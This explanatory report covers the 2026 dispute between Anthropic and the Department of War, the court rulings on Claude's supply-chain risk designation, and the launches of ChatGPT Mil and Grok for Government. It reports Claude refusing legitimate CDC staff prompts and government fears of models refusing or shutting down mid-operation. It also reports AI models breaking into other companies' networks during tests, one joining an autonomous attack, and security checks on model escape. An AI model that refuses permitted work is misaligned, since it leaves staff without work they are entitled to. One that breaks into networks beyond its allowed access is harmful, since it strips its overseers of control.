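The government also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some staff prompts in 2025. Staff were using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. So the incident is evidence that a model's safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work, but weak evidence about the version the military used.

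Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not see the department's prompts. This makes it less likely that Anthropic could have interrupted a mission. It also means Anthropic was asking for a promise it could not check, which the department refused to make.

### From the deadline to the designation

On 24 February 2026, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth nevertheless gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. These threats are difficult to reconcile, because the first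 implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In the private talks, he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

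The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some, including the department, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

Anthropic received the formal paperwork on 4 March in two letters, each citing a different law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about the start of September.

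Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He still sent Amodei new contract language on 4 March with the message "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

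The status of Anthropic's 2025 award is unclear. The department canceled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but the government later argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

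The law in the California case, section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this definition.

Much of the case concerned what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Nobody disputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risks of new versions. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

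Cloud providers and the department test each new version before use. Tests might miss a well-hidden flaw, so the worry about updates is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic in particular. Lin found that the government's case for distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism, and that punishing it for this violated the First Amendment. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. The law allows an exclusion only if no less drastic measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record described which ones the department had considered.

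The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms privately. The timing partly supports this, since officials acted only after the company refused. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without the department recording any supply-chain concern. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. A signed contract would not have removed that risk, so it is hard to see why Michael was still trying to finish one on 4 March.

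Lin overturned the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using the company's products. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The ruling did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not put Claude on GenAI.mil.

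### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The other letter cited section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court described Anthropic's questions as "novel and difficult" in its order, but it decided that the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict outweighed a financial risk to one company. According to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, which led Anthropic to file a second petition. The court combined the two petitions.

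The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

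The majority's concern about shutdowns seems to conflict with the evidence that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, though a model can also refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, without any remote access. The stronger objection to the majority's concern is that other companies' models can refuse requests too.

At a hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in the supplier, could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Lin had accepted much the same description but concluded that it gave the department no reason to single out Anthropic.

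Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The 2018 law allows a shorter procedure in urgent cases, and the two sides disagreed about whether this case was urgent.

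The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court has reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

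### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed separate designations, which Hegseth had made on the same day under different laws. The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The department's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
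| While the case was pending | Designation blocked from 26 March | Designation left in force |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Position in December 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

A week after Lin's ruling, the department told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had also described section 4713 as a separate authority. So the D.C. Circuit did not overturn Lin's ruling, and Lin had no power to cancel the designation under review there.

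The department has one valid designation, which is enough to keep Claude out of its systems. Lin's ruling still matters to Anthropic's other business because Hegseth's original ban remains blocked. That ban would have stopped defense contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

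The rulings are legally compatible, but Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it had not. Anthropic cited this conflict as one reason for a rehearing. The Ninth Circuit may also have to consider it, because the government appealed Lin's temporary order there. That court put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

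### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The department's classified systems are separate from GenAI.mil and have different suppliers and security rules. One of them, the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, used Claude to sort and analyze intelligence.

Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, but Michael later said that Claude was the only model in use on the classified networks. Lin's temporary order did not prevent the department from replacing Claude, and the section 4713 designation remained in force throughout.

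*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by early June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that the department missed its target of removing Claude by the end of August because several systems had Claude built in.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the department would finish by the end of the month. He also said that work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or the amount of work.

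The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven only days earlier. This conflicts with Michael's account, unless he meant that staff had switched to other models while Claude remained installed, or parts of Maven switched at different times. In either case, "months ago" was at best incomplete.

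Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Sankar was in a position to know about Maven, but Palantir also had an interest in telling critics of the Pentagon, a major customer, that the change had gone smoothly.

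These accounts make it likely that Claude was gone from the classified systems by early October. The broader claim that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products is less certain, because the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun deploying the company's newer Mythos model around April, after the designation. None of the October accounts covered what happened to that work.

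Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no test results, and the difference may be due more to the models' ages than to their makers, because staff had been using whichever version of Claude was already installed, while the replacements were new.

One official with access to GenAI.mil on the unclassified side paid for Claude at home and said they could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is not a fair comparison of the models, because the official mainly blamed the portal, which could not connect to an email inbox or let other software use its models.

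### The agreements with eight companies

The department had begun signing up other suppliers for its classified networks well before Claude was gone. Its release on the subject, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies:

- SpaceX
- OpenAI
- Google
- NVIDIA
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The department announced the first seven on 1 May 2026 and added Oracle later that day, so some reports count only seven. Oracle (2026) published its own announcement the same day.

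All eight agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for data classified up to Secret. Level 7 refers to more highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 does not appear in DISA's published scale, and Breaking Defense called it a "semi-official" term.

The companies agreed to provide their technology for "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. The release does not include the contracts, which may set additional conditions for some suppliers.

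A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement were already on contract, while others were still working out the details. More than a month after the announcement, the department was still testing replacements for Claude.

The eight companies do different things, so the department did not gain eight direct substitutes for Claude, although it described them all as frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Google develop leading models of their own. NVIDIA is best known for chips, while Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services on which customers can use various models. Reflection is a startup that develops open models, which customers can run on their own computers.

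The new agreements were not for GenAI.mil, although the release also promoted the portal and its 1.3 million users at the time. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal under separate agreements for unclassified work.

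## ChatGPT Mil: from agreement to launch

OpenAI and the department announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Staff got access 203 days later, on 31 August, after engineers had built a version separate from the public one and taken it through security testing. The launch missed OpenAI's target of early July. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" condition that Anthropic had refused and said the product would still have safeguards. Outsiders cannot fully check the terms because only parts of OpenAI's agreements with the department are public.

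### The February agreement

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deal. The difficulty was the "all lawful uses" clause, which prevented the company from ruling out a use on moral or technical grounds. Google and xAI had already agreed to it. Some OpenAI employees wanted a deal to avoid giving xAI's Grok an advantage, according to one person who knew about the discussions.

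Early reports differed on how much OpenAI had loosened its restrictions for the military. Albergotti wrote that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails, so it might refuse some requests. The Jerusalem Post reported that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users, although some guardrails remained. Both accounts could be right. OpenAI may have used the contract to waive many of its rules for customers, while leaving the guardrails that shape ChatGPT's behavior largely unchanged.

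OpenAI said the agreement covered only unclassified use on GenAI.mil and that any other use would need a new or modified agreement. The day after the announcement, Emil Michael told technology executives at a White House event that the military also wanted AI models on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI signed an agreement for those networks on 27 February.

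### Almost seven months to launch

The Department of War's announcement of the February agreement, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, gave no launch date. On 16 June, OpenAI's Mohammed Husain told a conference that ChatGPT would go live "extremely soon" and that the company hoped to say more in early July, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). As of 2 July, new models were still only planned, Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT launched about eight weeks after Husain's target, and neither OpenAI nor the department explained the delay in its launch statement.

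OpenAI reached other government customers sooner. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could use the company's newest models, the GPT-5.6 series, through ChatGPT Enterprise. That product was approved under FedRAMP, the government-wide security program for cloud services. This suggests that the delay came more from the department's own environment and tests than from a shortage of finished models.

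In its launch release, the Department of War called ChatGPT Mil the "adoption phase" of a partnership dating from 2025. That is some evidence of a link to OpenAI's 2025 award, but the department did not say the award was paying for the product.

### Preparing a model for controlled information

A former defense official told Nextgov that preparing a model for GenAI.mil is "arduous," but was describing frontier models in general, so the account cannot show which step delayed ChatGPT.

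The work starts with setting up the separate environment that controlled unclassified information (CUI) requires. ChatGPT Mil runs in a government-approved cloud. When a clerk uploads a draft contract, the file should stay on servers in that cloud, separate from those used for the public service.

Next, engineers have to find computing power for it. OpenAI cannot lend the department spare capacity from its public service, because the two would no longer be separate. The number of users is only a rough guide to how much computing power is needed. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and uploading a 200-page regulation uses far more of them than asking for a shorter email. Husain expected demand for tokens to grow because the most valuable work uses the most.

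The system also has to track users and what the former official called their "unique security conditions". The official gave no examples, but one might be a contractor who is allowed to see files from one program but not another. If the system loses track of these conditions, a shared folder could expose a document to someone who isn't authorized to read it.

Engineers then compile the data the model will draw on and try to anticipate what people will ask. This presumably gives testers realistic requests to try before millions of people send their own.

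Finally, the system has to pass security checks by both DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

The NSA's checks cover whether the model could escape, which is a reasonable concern. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) noted. Kelley also reported that one of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack weeks before agencies got access to the series. A chatbot that can only read files and write replies has fewer ways to do damage than a model that can operate other software, but the risk will grow if the department connects ChatGPT Mil to more of its systems.

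### What users got

The department listed four main features at launch and said more would follow:

- **Chat:** the user types a request and ChatGPT replies.
- **Files:** the user can upload documents for ChatGPT to work on.
- **Projects:** a project keeps the files and conversations from a long piece of work in one place.
- **Custom GPTs:** these are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a recurring job, much like the agents staff had made with Google's tool.

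A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could set up repeatable tasks, such as filling out travel forms. The person also described an "Offline Search" feature that gives detailed citations and can take in new information when refreshed. The name suggests it searches a stored collection instead of the live web. If so, its answers about recent events will be only as current as the last refresh.

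Government employees could already build custom GPTs and share them with colleagues in ChatGPT Gov, an earlier OpenAI product, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Gov ਦੀ ਪੇਸ਼ਕਸ਼*. But custom GPTs may not last. On 26 October, less than two months after ChatGPT Mil launched, OpenAI stopped some business customers from creating new ones and told them to use a different tool, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI will eventually retire existing custom GPTs too. It exempted FedRAMP workspaces from the ban on new ones and did not mention ChatGPT Mil, so military users may have longer. An office planning to build many custom GPTs still has reason to ask how long OpenAI will support them.

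### An example: reconciling two reports

An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Nobody has published an account of a unit doing this, so the following example is hypothetical and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a maintenance report lists 12 trucks out of service, each waiting for a fuel pump. A supply report from the same week lists nine of those pumps as delivered. A logistician needs to know how many trucks the mechanics can repair by Friday.

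1. The logistician checks that both reports are unclassified, creates a project and uploads them.
2. The logistician asks ChatGPT to match the orders, list every disagreement and give the row in each report.
3. ChatGPT lists nine pumps that supply staff recorded as delivered and maintenance staff recorded as missing. It lists the other three as missing in both reports.
4. The logistician checks the rows and calls the repair shop. Seven pumps arrived after the maintenance staff wrote their report, and two went to the wrong unit.
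5. ChatGPT drafts an update with the correct figures: the mechanics can repair seven trucks, and five must wait.
6. The logistician saves the instructions as a custom GPT for next week.

ChatGPT saves time on the comparison and the draft, but it could not have found the two lost pumps because neither file gave their location. It might also skip an order or confuse two similar order numbers, so the logistician asks for rows and checks them. If both reports were tidy spreadsheets with the same order numbers, an ordinary formula would match them more reliably. A language model is more useful when one report is a table and the other is three pages of notes.

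### Which model is it?

The department did not name the underlying model in its launch release. The only public identification comes from an unnamed OpenAI source, who told Vincent that it was 5.4 Terra and that GPT-5.6 Terra would replace it "soon".

OpenAI had newer models than GPT-5.4 when ChatGPT Mil launched. GPT-5.5 had reached Amazon's cloud service in June, and the GPT-5.6 series was available to other government customers four weeks before the launch. By late October, OpenAI was introducing GPT-6.1 Terra in some of its commercial products.

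Some lag is normal on GenAI.mil, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had arrived eight weeks after its commercial release. An older model is probably good enough for shortening a memo. The version matters more when officials say that Gemini is better at one task and ChatGPT at another, because a single upgrade can make such comparisons out of date.

### Data and safeguards

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised that data on GenAI.mil stays in the government environment. It also said it does not use the data to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported this more broadly, as a promise not to train any of OpenAI's models on the data. OpenAI's wording would not prevent it from using the data to improve a model made only for the government, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

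OpenAI also said that safeguards apply at the model and platform levels, but did not list them. Model-level safeguards usually include training a model to refuse certain requests. Platform-level safeguards are checks around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

In the same sentence, OpenAI said that the safeguards support "all lawful uses", which is hard to reconcile with the standard guardrails Albergotti described. For example, the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A military can lawfully choose targets, so if ChatGPT Mil has the same guardrails, it will refuse some requests that the contract permits. These refusals are unlikely to affect staff who use it for travel forms.

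### Would the military use it in combat?

Before the launch, officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov on background that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The department was testing other tools for that. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power.

This is a statement of intent, and the published terms do not make it a ban. The department has insisted throughout that it may use the AI it buys for any lawful purpose, and combat can be lawful. Officials could change their minds without breaking any known promise to OpenAI.

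The limit on classified data is a more dependable barrier, since most plans for real strikes presumably contain classified information, which GenAI.mil cannot hold. OpenAI's argument about connectivity is weaker because it applies to a soldier in a trench but not to a headquarters with a good network.

A lot of military work also falls between office chores and attacks. OpenAI suggested that combatant commands, which run military operations, could use ChatGPT Mil to draft transportation requirements. A unit needs fuel and spare parts to fight, so ChatGPT Mil could support a combat operation without anyone using it to pick a target. Military Times distinguished GenAI.mil from the classified AI that the department is developing for combat. The two run on different networks, but they will sometimes support the same operation.

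### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Most of the published criticism concerns OpenAI's separate agreement for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the agreement's three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language OpenAI published was less absolute. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy. For instance, one clause barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

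Surveillance raised a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported that some legal and policy experts saw a possible gap because the law's limits on large-scale analysis of Americans' data are unclear. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the deal, so the public had to take the company's word for the rest.

OpenAI responded on 2 March by publishing new contract wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

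The addition addresses much of the criticism, though the word "intentionally" could still allow an analysis that collects Americans' data while looking for something else. OpenAI also argued that it does not rely on the contract alone. It runs its own safety systems, keeps the models in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances, so it expects to be able to verify that the department respects the red lines. OpenAI said it believed its contract gave better guarantees than earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original one.

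OpenAI did not say in that post whether any of this applies to GenAI.mil, which has its own agreement. Staff could use GenAI.mil to analyze unclassified personal data.

A second dispute began in September 2026, when The Intercept published contract documents it had obtained by suing the department. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) One document, an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, said this probably meant "little or no safeguards".

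OpenAI replied that the document was an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the department had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. OpenAI and the department had also signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to an amendment with the same number.

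OpenAI's account is still plausible, since the company said publicly in February that it would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. But even a rejected draft shows what the department asked for. The Intercept reported no connection between the "Mission Models" and ChatGPT Mil, which the department describes as a product for office work.

OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains all three red lines. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, doubted that such limits mean much when the same contracts have company engineers working closely with the military. The February amendment for classified networks allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section before releasing the document.

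## Grok for Government: from agreement to launch

On 22 December 2025, the department signed an agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil, aiming to deploy it in early 2026. Staff did not get access until 31 August 2026. By then, Grok's maker had a new owner and a new name. The department had also stopped mentioning a feature it had advertised, live information from the social network X, and has not made clear whether Grok for Government includes it.

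Critics of the government's use of Grok mostly cite the public chatbot, which praised Hitler in 2025 and later drew complaints over sexualized images of real people. Much less public evidence exists about how the government version behaves.

### The missed target

*Pentagon Taps Elon Musk's xAI To Power Military AI Platform* (Ashraf, 2025) reported that the department signed and announced the agreement on Monday 22 December. In January, Hegseth visited SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, where Elon Musk introduced him to the staff. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*, Hegseth said that Grok and Gemini would be on all the military's classified and unclassified networks that month, but the article's direct quotation gives the timing only as "very soon". When he announced Grok's addition, Hegseth also criticized AI models that "won't allow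 you to fight wars". Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Hegseth meant Anthropic's models.

If "early 2026" meant by the end of March, Grok launched five months late. Neither the department nor the company explained the delay at the launch. ChatGPT also had to pass security testing and launched on the same day, so the department may have caused part of the delay.

SpaceX bought xAI in February, and in March Musk said Grok was so flawed that it had to be "rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Gizmodo (2026). But by mid-June the department was already using a government version of Grok in Maven, on its classified networks. Although that version may not have been ready for GenAI.mil, the department probably wasn't just waiting for a working model.

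### Who supplies Grok?

The supplier has used several names, but Musk has controlled it throughout.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | xAI bought the company that owns X |
| 14 July 2025 | The department listed xAI's prototype award under the name AIQ Phase LLC |
| 22 December 2025 | The department signed the GenAI.mil agreement with "xAI" |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI, including X |
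| 6 July 2026 | xAI became SpaceXAI |
| 31 August 2026 | The department launched "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" |
| 4 October 2026 | Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI |

The dates of the two purchases come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in June. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the sale.

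Musk announced in May that xAI would stop being a separate company and that its products would move into SpaceX, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand* (2026). xAI took the name SpaceXAI and a new logo in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The October change to SpaceXSI followed President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

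"Starshield AI" is harder to explain. SpaceX's *Starshield* describes Starshield as a satellite network for government customers. The glossary in SpaceX's June filing defines Starshield the same way and calls the company's government version of Grok "xAI Gov", but it has no entry for "Starshield AI".

Based on two SpaceX job advertisements, Starshield AI is most likely a brand for the company's government AI products and not a separate company. *Member of Technical Staff, Government* mentions "Starshield AI frontier models (e.g., Grok family)", and *Mission Integration Engineer, AI (Starshield)* places Starshield within Special Programs, which supports national security work. The department has not linked Grok on GenAI.mil to the Starshield satellites.

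The Department of War identified the contracting party in December as xAI but did not specify a legal entity. After the merger, xAI continued as X.AI Holdings LLC until at least June, so the department may not have needed a new agreement when the owner changed. In its launch release, the department named only Starshield AI and did not mention a contract.

News reports often apply the newer names to older contracts. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) said a contract with Starshield AI came more than a year before the launch, and Quiroz-Gutierrez named SpaceXAI as the winner of the 2025 award. Both apparently meant the July 2025 agreement, but the department's notice of it uses neither name.

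### The promised feed from X

In December, the department said Grok would give users "real‑time global insights from the X platform", which it called a "decisive information advantage". The department did not mention X in August.

SpaceXSI advertises real-time search of the web, X and news on its page for government customers, but does not mention GenAI.mil there. The version of Grok on the portal may have different features, because the company had to adapt it to the department's rules.

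A live feed could help a logistician learn about a strike at a port from posts on X before a newspaper covers it. But the same search could also return a rumor, or a false post meant to mislead the military. Searching also creates a security problem, because it may send words from the user's question, which could include controlled information, to an outside system.

These problems do not rule out the X feed, because Gemini can already search the web from GenAI.mil. The department may have dropped the feed, postponed it, or included it without saying so.

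### Modes, projects and playbooks

At launch, the Department of War listed Grok's features without explaining them, including three "adaptive reasoning modes" called Auto, Fast and Expert. Going by the names, Fast gives a quick answer, Expert spends longer working through the problem, and Auto chooses between them.

Fast should be enough for shortening an email, but Expert is better for comparing three long bids against the same requirements, which involves many details. The extra time doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a user who leaves Grok on Auto may get a quick reply to a question that needed more care.

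Projects are "persistent" and presumably work like those in ChatGPT Mil. Workspaces are "customizable", but the department did not say how they differ from projects or whether colleagues can share them.

The department said that playbooks "capture and scale institutional knowledge" and that staff can reuse them. They are probably saved instructions for a recurring task, much like custom GPTs in ChatGPT Mil. The department gave market research by acquisition staff as one use of Grok, so a playbook for that might work like this:

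1. A contracting officer has to find companies that can repair generators. The officer writes down the questions to ask about each company, the documents to check and the format of the final report.
2. The officer saves these instructions as a playbook and tests it on a market the office already knows well.
3. A colleague who needs forklifts repaired runs the same playbook with new documents.
4. The colleague checks Grok's report against those documents before using it.

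A playbook could be especially useful in the military, where people change jobs often and take their knowledge with them. But it also spreads mistakes. If the first officer forgot to ask whether a company was allowed to do government work, everyone who used the playbook would leave out the same question.

The department did not name the Grok model that the product uses. Musk said in May that a new model had finished its main training and would be released to the public within weeks, but nobody has said publicly whether GenAI.mil uses it.

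### Failures of the public chatbot

Grok's best-known failure came a week before xAI's 2025 award. After an update on 7 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in some replies on X, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). xAI said it had removed the posts and added controls to block hate speech, according to Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI's Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*.

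By early 2026, the main complaint about Grok concerned images. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported in February that regulators were looking into xAI after Grok spread sexualized images. In mid-2026, a British Labour MP filed a High Court claim alleging that Grok had made sexually explicit images of her without her consent, according to SecureWorld (2026). French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether someone had used the controversy over Grok's deepfakes to inflate xAI's value before a corporate deal. SecureWorld also mentioned reports that people inside xAI were worried about unsolved technical problems with Grok producing child sexual abuse material.

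SpaceX warned investors in May that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have looser guardrails, increased its legal and regulatory risks, according to Particle's *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. It had also set aside about $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, some of them over sexualized images. This shows that SpaceX expected to lose or settle some cases, but it does not prove that every allegation is true.

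### How much of this applies to the government version?

Vincent described Grok for Government as a Grok model adapted for federal use, so it probably shares some of the public model's faults. These likely include any factual errors that come from the public model's training data, unless the company has corrected them.

Other failures are less likely to carry over. The three modes the department listed do not include "Spicy", "Unhinged" or any image generator. The public chatbot's praise of Hitler followed a change to its standing instructions, and the government version could have different ones. The incident is still relevant because it shows the company released a change without catching an obvious problem. The department has not explained who approves updates on GenAI.mil or how they test them, so it is unclear whether the same could happen there.

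The strongest evidence that the government version was in use comes from a lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of the company's data centers. On 15 June, the Justice Department filed a brief defending xAI and arguing that the case threatened military operations. The brief included a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, that Grok was in use in Maven. Stanley praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" of what he called the "Grok Gov Model", according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

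The article's quotations do not fully support its headline. Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours and, separately, that Maven now used Grok. Maven originally ran on Claude, and the quotations do not show when it began using Grok, so they do not establish that Grok had any part in those strikes.

Stanley's praise is also weak evidence of quality. He gave it to support the supplier in a lawsuit, and the article includes no measurements. Emil Michael's later remark that Grok was "way faster" than Claude and ChatGPT is about speed on classified work. Neither man addressed whether Grok gives accurate or unbiased answers to the office questions people ask on GenAI.mil.

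The department has generally answered questions about the portal's models by pointing to their security approval. After the August launches, a reporter asked whether ChatGPT Mil was permitted for intelligence analysis and targeting. A Pentagon official replied that tools on GenAI.mil could handle controlled information at IL5, but did not address those uses, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. Security approval would not prevent Grok from writing a biased summary of a personnel file.

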